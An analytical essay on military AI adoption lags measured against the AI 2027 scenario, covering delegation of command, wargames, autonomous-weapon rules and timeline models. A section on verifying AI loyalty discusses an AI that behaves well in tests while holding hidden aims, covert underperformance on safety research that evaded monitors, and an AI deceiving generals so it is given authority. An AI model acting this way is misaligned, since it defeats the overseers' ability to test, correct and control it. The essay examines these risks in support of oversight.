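In AI 2027, the United States leads China in AI by about three months in late 2027. Whether this gives it a military lead depends on how quickly each side can put its AI to military use. If China gets the same capability three months later, it can still use it first if its adoption lag is more than three months shorter than the American one. The lags below are illustrative, not estimates.

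| US adoption lag | PLA adoption lag | Who can use the capability first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | United States, by 3 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | China, by 3 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | United States, by 9 months |
| 60 months | 54 months | China, by 3 months |
| 60 months | 72 months | United States, by 15 months |

If adoption takes the US military six months, roughly as it does in the race ending, the PLA would have to adopt AI twice as fast to cancel out a three-month American lead. If it takes five years, the PLA would only have to be 5 percent faster. The longer adoption takes, the more the military balance depends on which force adopts AI faster, and the less it depends on which laboratory finished first. Slow adoption can also widen the American lead, since a PLA that took 20 percent longer than a five-year American process would fall 15 months behind instead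 of three.

The calculation treats the capability as fixed, whereas in AI 2027 the models keep improving. A force that had already connected its units and trained its staff could load a newer model when one became available, so the first side to integrate AI might be using the second-best model. In late 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's progress in algorithms every week, so a model three months behind could be much worse. The American lead would then matter more than it does in the table.

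The result would also depend on the kind of warfare. In cyber operations both lags could be short, so a lead of a few months might keep most of its value. China could well win a race to field simple drones despite having worse AI, because it has the factories. In joint command, where the PLA looks weakest, the United States might stay ahead even if it lost its entire lead in AI models.

If the PLA is slow to adopt AI, the United States could more safely pause AI development, which the worried researchers in AI 2027 want. But American officials could not count on the PLA being slow, because it hides its progress and false reports may mislead even its own commanders. China's leaders would face the same uncertainty about the Pentagon. In August 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, some in Beijing call for action against Taiwan because they expect America's lead in AI to become a military lead very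 soon. If they thought the Pentagon would need several years to adopt AI, they would expect more time to catch up and have less reason to attack at once.

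## Whether commanders would give authority to an AI they cannot verify

Chinese leaders would probably want proof of an AI's loyalty before letting it direct their army, and American generals have good reason to want the same. Yet in several scenarios commanders hand over authority without it. In AI 2027 the American generals do so in mid-2028, on the advice of an AI that is deceiving them. The scenarios rarely spell out the argument behind such a decision, but it runs roughly as follows:

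1. In tests and wargames, the AI makes better military decisions than human commanders.
2. Commanders believe that a rival is handing decisions to AI, or soon will.
3. Waiting for human approval slows a force so much that it would lose to one that doesn't wait.
4. Therefore commanders will give the AI authority, even though they can't tell what it is aiming at.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption, which is that commanders fear the rival more than they fear their own AI.

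### What winning a wargame proves

Few people would dispute that a superhuman AI could win wargames, but it is less clear how much the wins would prove, because a wargame measures how well someone plays by its rules. In August 2020, an AI from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulator contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The AI always had its opponent's exact position, and it relied on head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid. AI first flew against a human pilot in real aircraft three years later, with safety pilots on board.

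In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models play all eight imaginary countries in a simulation covering two weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US-Chinese crisis to 214 national security experts and to models imitating teams of them. The models broadly agreed with the humans, but could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

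Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar exercise with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and none chose to give in. These figures aren't estimates of what an AI would do in a real crisis, because the models chose from a list of options in a game where nobody could die, and better models have appeared since.

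Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline. An officer who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly underestimated how aggressive it could be.

### Why tests can't settle what an AI is aiming at

Suppose the Pentagon wants to know how often an AI planner proposes an unlawful target. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and the planner never proposes one, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the trials resemble real use, but testers know how to work on that problem.

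The method fails if the AI has aims of its own and can tell when it is in a test. A disloyal AI would try as hard as a loyal one to win the wargames, because winning is how it gets authority. If an officer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is disloyal, and both kinds would pass every test, that estimate should still be 10 percent after 1,000 passes. The tests would show only that the AI is very capable, which makes disloyalty more dangerous.

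The AI's aims needn't be sinister. Training might have taught it to get the highest score in exercises, which resembles winning a war with acceptable losses but isn't the same.

Two findings from 2026 suggest that this problem already arises in practice. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that one of the company's models underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the situation, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model about its behaviour is evidently a poor substitute for observing it. Neither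 model was trying to take military power, but in both cases people were late to learn something important about a model's behaviour.

Developers have better ways to test a model than counting its wins. They can read its written reasoning, study its internal workings, use another AI to monitor it, or stage a fake emergency that it takes for a real one. All of these methods can catch a present-day model misbehaving. With a superhuman AI, developers staging an emergency would have to fool a system smarter than they are, and any monitor smart enough to keep up with it would itself need checking.

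Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that evidence of models bypassing their guardrails helped push the Trump administration towards more testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This standard is sensible for a drone, but an AI commander that behaved perfectly until it controlled the missiles would also seem to meet it until correction became impossible.

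The memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling or altering a military AI without the government's knowledge and approval, which is understandable after the administration's dispute with Anthropic. But the developer is likely to be the first to discover a hidden flaw, and it would have to convince the Pentagon before it could act.

Armed forces already trust generals whose loyalty they can't verify, but a general has a record of several decades, a family, and a career to lose, and would need other officers to join any plot. If an AI runs a whole force, every headquarters may be using copies of the same model, with the same flaws. The copies could also coordinate much better than a group of disloyal officers.

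### Fear of the enemy and fear of the AI

The argument requires only that commanders believe a rival is delegating, and such beliefs can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officers thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. Secret software is much harder to detect than missiles, so mistakes about a rival's use of AI could last longer.

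Even if China did give an unverified AI control of its army, the United States might do better to wait than to do the same, because China's AI might fail or turn against its owners.

Some rough numbers show how much fear the argument needs. Suppose that giving an AI command would cut the chance of losing a war from 30 to 10 percent, and that losing the war and losing control of the AI would be equally bad. Delegation is then the better bet as long as the chance of losing control is below about 22 percent. The acceptable risk changes quickly with the assumptions:

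| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| War is certain, and both disasters are equally bad | About 22 percent |
| War is certain, and losing control is five times worse | About 4 percent |
| The chance of war is 10 percent, and both disasters are equally bad | About 2 percent |

In AI 2027, the two countries are at peace when the generals decide whether to give the AI authority, and losing control of it means the death of nearly everyone. On these assumptions, the generals should accept only a tiny risk of losing control. They might still delegate, because people in a panic don't weigh risks this way, or because they think the risk is tiny.

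The greater difficulty is that the generals' estimates would come from the AI itself. In AI 2027, Agent-5 tells them how dangerous China is and how much Agent-5's new weapons would help, and its own record is the main reason for trusting it. An AI seeking authority could bias all of these estimates toward giving it more. A general could resist this only with a source of information that didn't pass through the AI, but Agent-5 also takes over intelligence analysis.

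### When human approval takes too long

Speed is a very good reason to automate some decisions. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves might appear 30 kilometres from a ship and cover a kilometre every second, which leaves 30 seconds to notice it, identify it and fire. That is too little time for officers to confer. But most of the decisions that shape a campaign, such as where to send the fleet, leave time to deliberate. A carrier group travelling at 30 knots moves only five nautical miles while an admiral spends ten minutes on its orders.

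Armed forces automated the fastest decisions decades ago. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, links radar to missiles and has a mode that lets it fire by itself at anything that meets preset conditions, unless an operator stops it. Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, has a similar mode. Both have killed people they were supposed to protect or leave alone, but the accidents don't all support the same conclusion about whether to trust automation.

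On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Humans made the decision to fire. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was descending towards them. This case is a problem for the view that human approval makes a system safe, because a decent AI would probably not have fired.

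Patriot failed in nearly the opposite way during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 it classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. Its operators, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing two airmen. After that, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched at once and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre reports that the false track may have come from interference between Patriot radars placed close together in a crowded war zone, a problem that hadn't shown up on the test range.

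The Army kept using Patriot, which partly supports the scenarios. Armed forces will evidently tolerate an automated system that kills their own side if they think doing without it would be worse. But Patriot defends a limited area against a limited set of threats, its crew can switch it off, it cannot persuade anyone to leave it on, and its mistakes stay small enough to investigate afterwards.

The argument from speed is stronger when applied to large numbers of small decisions. An army with 10,000 autonomous drones couldn't have a person approve every shot. Commanders could still set the area, the hours, the permitted targets and the number of weapons, and let the drones act within those limits. The argument from speed best supports this arrangement, which delegates thousands of decisions without giving an AI the authority to decide what the war is for.

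### What the rules permit

Existing rules would put some obstacles in the way of an AI commander, though fewer than many people think.

| Rule | What it asks for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Human judgment over the use of force, and senior review of new autonomous weapons | May not cover command software |
| US-Chinese statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No means of checking |
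| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out the President's nuclear decisions | A statement of policy |
| Senate committee's draft act for fiscal 2027 | Supervision and shut-off for autonomous weapons, no AI decision to launch nuclear ones | Silent on choosing nuclear targets |
| UN decision, November 2026 | Two years of drafting on autonomous weapons | May never bind anyone |

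The most important document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Every weapon must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

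The same weapon can count as autonomous or not depending on how a force uses it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, though operators have used it with a person making the final decision. Making it autonomous might therefore take a new order but no new engineering. The boundary can also shift during an attack. If a commander sends a swarm against a particular tank formation and the tanks scatter before it arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to hunt them one by one.

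The directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding. Many people believe it bans them, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who shares the confusion, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". Cyber weapons are exempt from the approval requirement, as are human-supervised defences like Patriot. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review if there is an urgent military need, and an arms race with China would presumably count as one.

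An AI commander may not need this approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people apply the directive to drones and munitions, even though the software that assigns their targets may be making the real decision. Under that narrow reading, officials could review every new drone and never review the AI that commands the fleet. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This seems right, and would at least require a senior official to approve an Agent-5 with authority to fire.

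The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break", and Horowitz agreed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is much more pessimistic, and takes the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that it won't keep meaningful safeguards. The updated directive should settle some of this disagreement.

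It is hard to judge from outside how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. In 2023 officials repeatedly refused to tell reporters which weapons had been through the review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

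Congress may add firmer rules. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require a way to stop an autonomous weapon, manual control as a backup, and records of how the weapon chose its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, which might have helped with Patriot. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would have to test them faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

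The clearest commitments to human control cover nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use them, and the Senate draft would make it illegal in the United States for AI to decide to launch them. Neither would prevent AI from analysing warnings of an attack or advising on a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and one AI explaining what the radars show would have legal control, but little besides the AI's explanation on which to base the decision.

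International rules are further off. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with 128 states agreeing to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, so the agreement leaves that question open, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The News International. Even if the talks finish on time, they will end several months after the generals in AI 2027 make their decision.

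### Authority that nobody formally hands over

If staff approved nearly everything an AI recommended, it could also end up making most decisions without any general giving it authority or any rule changing. The officer who told Manson about accepting one Maven detection after another was already close to this.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Horowitz's remark that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to overtrust it is based on this study. Task difficulty and how confidently the adviser was described also affected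 participants' responses.

The participants were members of the public identifying pictures, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. Officers' training might protect them, but they also have less time. If the result carries over to officers, the dangerous period would come soon after the system is fielded, when few staff have seen it fail.

Surveys of officers suggest more caution. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has run survey experiments at the Army and Naval war colleges using descriptions of imaginary AI systems. Officers trusted a system more when a human oversaw it and when its purpose was not lethal, which is evidence against the idea that they would readily give up human oversight. But their opinions might change after six months of working with software that is nearly always right, and the systems they judged were far weaker than the ones in the scenarios.

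Career concerns can also make officers either more or less willing to rely on an AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. An officer who will be blamed for an AI's mistake has a reason to check its work. But an officer who rejects its advice and loses a ship will also have to explain why, and after enough correct recommendations, a loss may be harder to explain if the officer rejected the AI's advice than if the officer followed it.

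Routine approval is therefore a more believable route to an AI-run war than the meeting in AI 2027 where generals put aside their doubts. It could begin years before superintelligence, one headquarters at a time. It also gives the AI less authority, because people can stop approving its requests as long as the approval step exists. People who approve 300 ordinary strikes without much thought might still balk at a strike on their own headquarters, so a disloyal AI would have to make every request look normal.

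Armed forces could test how often the approval step catches bad recommendations. Airport security agencies insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, a headquarters could plant bad recommendations among the AI's real ones and count how many its staff reject.

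## What adoption delays do to the scenario dates

Slow military adoption delays only the scenario events that depend on armed forces. In AI 2027, OpenBrain develops both automated AI research and superintelligence in its data centres, so their dates would not change. AI in command, new weapons in service and a changed balance of power would come later, because they require soldiers, networks and equipment.

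| Scenario date | Type | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated, September 2027 (AI 2027) | Laboratory | Better models, enough computing power |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 (AI 2027) or 2028 (Situational Awareness) | Laboratory | The same |
| AI takes a large role in the armed forces, mid-2028 (AI 2027) | Military | Working networks, trained staff, commanders' consent |
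| Largely automated command, August 2028 (CFG's "Arms race") | Military | The same, with live data from the whole force |
| New weapons in the field, 2029 (AI 2027) | Military | Testing, factories, trained units |
| American forces reshaped, early 2030s (Situational Awareness) | Military | All of these, and new doctrine |

### Whether a lag could move the laboratory dates

Slow adoption could delay AI research by reducing the money available for it. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* argues that if customers automate their work more slowly than AI 2027 assumes, AI companies will earn less, buy less computing power for research and improve their models more slowly. This argument is about customers in general, and the Pentagon is a small one. Its July 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth up to $400 million. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* on the EA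 Forum puts the two companies' combined revenue in spring 2026 at roughly $45 billion a year, and it has grown since. Losing both contracts would have cost them about 1 percent of one year's revenue.

Politics could affect the dates more. A government that badly wanted AI for its armed forces could give a developer priority access to chips and electricity, which would bring the laboratory dates forward. If its generals reported that the software was years from being useful, the government might be more willing to pause AI development. FutureSearch, whose forecasters made their own versions of AI 2027's timeline models, expected superhuman coders to arrive later, partly because of government intervention.

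The laboratory dates also assume that a company can build superintelligence without much help from the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether AGI can be developed "in an Ivory Tower". If it can't, slow adoption would delay the technology itself, and armed forces would have no superintelligence to adopt in December 2027. Evidence from inside the companies partly favours AI 2027. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But Inference Magazine's reviewer thinks that AI research is limited mainly by how many experiments a company can run, so more code would help less than that figure suggests.

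### A simple model of the lag

Suppose that superintelligence does arrive in December 2027, and that adopting some new military capability would normally take *L* years. AI can speed up a fraction *f* of that time by a factor of *s*, and the rest goes at its usual pace. The new lag is then:

*L* × ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors.

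If *L* is 8 years, *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, AI cuts 4.8 years of work to about half a year and leaves the other 3.2 years unchanged. The new lag is about 3.7 years, so a lag that starts in December 2027 would end in about August 2031. These numbers are made up for illustration, although 8 years is close to the time Maven took to go from a memo to a contract covering every service.

The result depends much more on *f* than on *s*:

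| Share of the time AI can speed up (*f*) | Lag if AI is 10 times faster | Lag if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.6 | 3.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.8 | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.9 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.99 | 0.9 years | 1 month |

The lag can't fall below *L* × (1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes. With *f* at 0.6, an infinite speed-up would save only about six months more than a tenfold one. Keeping the speed-up at tenfold and raising *f* to 0.9 would save more than two years. Even if a tenfold speed-up applied to every step, it would shorten 8 years to almost ten months, which is still longer than the six months in AI 2027's race ending.

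The model leaves out overlap between steps, which can lengthen the lag, and preparation, which can shorten it. Overlap matters because *f* is a share of the calendar time, not of the work. Air Force squadrons are preparing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft while factories build them, so a faster factory would save no time if the squadrons weren't ready. If the armed forces in the illustration had finished two years' worth of the slow steps before December 2027, the lag would fall to about 1.7 years and the date would be earlier, in August 2029. Those two years of preparation would save more time than making the AI infinitely fast. The US Army, which knew what it was preparing for, prepared its bombers this way before it had an atomic bomb.

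### Software, aircraft and whole forces

The next table applies the model to three kinds of change. The baselines come from real programmes, *s* is 10, and the values of *f* are judgements.

| Change | Baseline | *f* | New lag | Date, starting from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in existing command centres | NATO's Maven, 21 months | 0.7 | 8 months | August 2028 |
| New autonomous platforms | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, 5½ years | 0.6 | 2½ years | June 2030 |
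| Force-wide change during a war | Ukraine's drones, about 4 years | 0.4 | 2½ years | Mid-2030 |
| Force-wide change in peacetime | US aircraft carriers, 22 years | 0.4 | 14 years | Early 2042 |

For software, AI could do most of the paperwork, data cleaning and security scanning, but staff would still have to learn when to trust it. The resulting date is only a month or two later than AI 2027's mid-2028. If the Pentagon could add the model as quickly as it replaced Claude, the lag would be under three months. So AI 2027's timing is reasonable for an AI that advises headquarters and drafts their orders. The estimate doesn't cover when commanders would let the AI give orders itself, because that depends on trust, and no past programme provides a baseline for it.

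Even with the speed-up, a jet built on the Air Force's schedule would miss the 2029 date that AI 2027 gives for new weapons, and the scenario's interceptors and intercontinental missiles probably would too. A simple attack drone like the LUCAS could arrive in time.

Force-wide change has the widest range, from 2030 to 2042, and neither the Ukraine baseline nor the carrier baseline fits well. Ukraine's four years include the speed-ups from fighting for survival, so AI might shorten that time less. The carriers' 22 years include a long wait for better aircraft engines and radios, which a superhuman engineer could have shortened. Using Maven's first nine and a half years would give a date around the end of 2033, but that baseline is too short because Maven has not yet produced integration. AI 2027 does not show any force going through this change.

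A later start would move all of these dates. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland returned to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, most of them current or former US officials. Their median date was 2032 for systems like AGI and 2038 for systems like superintelligence. The sample came from professional networks, so it may overrepresent people who already worry about AI. If these respondents are right, armed forces would have years to practise with AGI before superintelligence arrived, whereas AI 2027 allows nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

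### The dispute over how fast AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, make the main case for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide the process into inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use those products, and reorganising work around them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, partly because their makers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes.

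Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A targeting aid trained on past strikes could fail in the same way. It might learn to recognise signs that a commander had already chosen the target, such as a second drone circling overhead, and then miss targets nobody had noticed yet.

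The essay excludes military AI from its analysis, partly because so much of it is classified. Its prediction that change will take decades therefore doesn't directly apply to armed forces, which may accept risks that a hospital would not if they fear losing a war.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They didn't need a contract, a training course or their hospital's approval, because a general-purpose model is easy to fit into almost any job. The group also argues that the only adopters that matter much to its scenario are AI companies, the government and the military.

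The reply is convincing about AI companies, which have few rules and are very good at using AI. It is weaker on the military, where its only evidence is the July 2025 contracts. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a phone, but an artillery officer can't lawfully do that with a secret target list and has to wait for someone to put the model on a classified network. Some units adopt AI aggressively, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven, but Maven still took years to reach the rest of the force.

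The two sides also disagree about how much experience AI needs to learn. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so a future AI might not need twenty years of road data. This is a good argument that AI could develop weapons with far fewer trials. But officials would still need thousands of successful trials to show that a weapon rarely fails, even if the AI learned to aim it quickly.

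In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, meaning AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all. Both groups thought AI might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that require very high reliability. AI has advanced quickly since the essay, but high test scores don't measure how often a system fails.

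Most of the remaining dispute is about *f*. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In the model, *f* would then stay well below 1 however large *s* becomes. The AI 2027 side expects superintelligence to work on these outside limits too, which would push *f* towards 1.

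Narayanan and Kapoor might object to this use of the model. They warn that mixing the two worldviews can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and the model combines AI 2027's date for superintelligence with slow human institutions. The combination is consistent only if some steps stay slow even when a superintelligence tries to speed them up. That seems likely for building factories and installing radios, but much less certain for changing officials' minds.

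### The West Point argument

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineer who has led software teams, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes "from decades to mere weeks". That pace would fit the fastest scenarios, but most of the essay is about the obstacles to reaching it.

Lavelle describes a cycle that runs from battlefield observations through ideas, basic science, design, testing and manufacturing to delivery. Skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage. If AGI made it plentiful, laboratories, test ranges, factories and networks would become the scarce inputs. The "weeks" would therefore apply to ideas and designs, which could then wait a long time for a factory.

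Lavelle mostly recommends finishing slow steps before AGI arrives. The Pentagon would pay for factories that can switch quickly between designs, and give them steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons. It would build the capacity to make drones while their software was still imperfect. It would also expand its test ranges and connect every platform to satellites, so that data from a two-hour flight or a two-week submarine patrol could reach a data centre in seconds.

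The factories and test ranges are good investments even if AGI comes late, because they would help with ordinary weapons too. The satellite plan is riskier. Lavelle says units without a connection won't benefit directly from AGI, but a submarine survives by staying hidden, and a transmission can reveal its position. Some forces would have to send their data later or not at all.

### Ways round the lag

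The lag matters least where AI can do damage without many people having to learn anything. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a May 2026 essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For a small hacking unit, *L* might be a few months even without superhuman AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators to imagine a company producing the equivalent of a million top-1-percent programmers at the touch of a button, and warned that this could seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

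Defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers because every hospital, port and supply depot has to install its own protection. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly said that the bottleneck in cyber defence is wide deployment, not the technology. A scenario's dates for cyberattacks can therefore stay the same. The scenarios disagree widely, however, about whether the attacks could defeat an army.

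AI developers could also do military work themselves, such as analysing satellite images, planning repairs or even flying surveillance drones, and sell the results to the Pentagon. The armed forces would need no new recruits and little retraining. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain similarly buys car factories without waiting for Congress. Selling military services would probably work well for intelligence and logistics. For combat, the company would need weapons, bases and legal permission, and the government might be afraid to let a private firm have them. The Pentagon removed Claude over two contract terms, so it would presumably not tolerate a supplier with its own combat aircraft.

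Most importantly, AI could manage the adoption itself. A superhuman AI could give every unit the equivalent of the Palantir engineers who sat beside soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. It could talk a mechanic through repairing an unfamiliar drone, which would replace some training instead of just speeding it up. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. All of this would raise *f*, which shortens the lag far more than making the AI faster does.

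How much a superhuman AI could shorten adoption delays depends partly on how persuasive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI would have to do that to get an admiral to agree to scrap his ships. But it might not need the admiral's agreement if it could convince the defense secretary, who has no career in the fleet to protect. Robert Gates pushed for mine-resistant trucks as defense secretary after reading about them, and an AI could get such a report to the right official much sooner. Congress would be harder to persuade because hundreds of members have local jobs to defend.

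### The danger of a long lag

Delaying a military advantage by several years doesn't necessarily make those years safer. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that trails in AI and must choose between waiting and attacking the leader's AI programme. If the benefits of AI come gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack. If they come abruptly and are likely to give the leader a decisive advantage, it has a strong reason to attack first. A country that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack.

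On this account a long lag is mostly reassuring, because even an abrupt improvement in AI becomes a gradual change in military power. But it also leaves the leader's data centres without new weapons to defend them for longer, 44 months in the 8-year illustration. A rival that expected to lose everything in August 2031 would have until then to attack, and its chances of success would fall every month. The less the rival expects to catch up during the lag, the more dangerous the lag becomes.

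The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. According to the Inference Magazine review, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten war, or even start one, before the Soviets succeeded, but it did not start one. This precedent is reassuring, but the country with a reason to strike early was the stronger one, and it was less frightened than a country facing permanent defeat would be.

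A force can also be weaker than usual while it is changing. A corps that has handed in its old network and is still learning the new one may fight worse than it would with either one fully in use. If its government has stopped buying older missiles because it expects AI to design better ones soon, the corps may run short of both. A force can stay in this condition for most of a decade, as the US Army did with its nuclear battle groups. A rival that adopts AI in smaller steps, or waits to adopt it, might find this a good time to act.

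Officials who expect a long lag may also feel less urgency. One respondent told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that people in national security "think they have time to act, react, and plan", but are slow at all three. Training crews and fitting vehicles with new radios takes about as long whenever it starts. An official who puts this work off until superintelligence arrives would still face the full lag, and would be two years behind a rival that started two years earlier.
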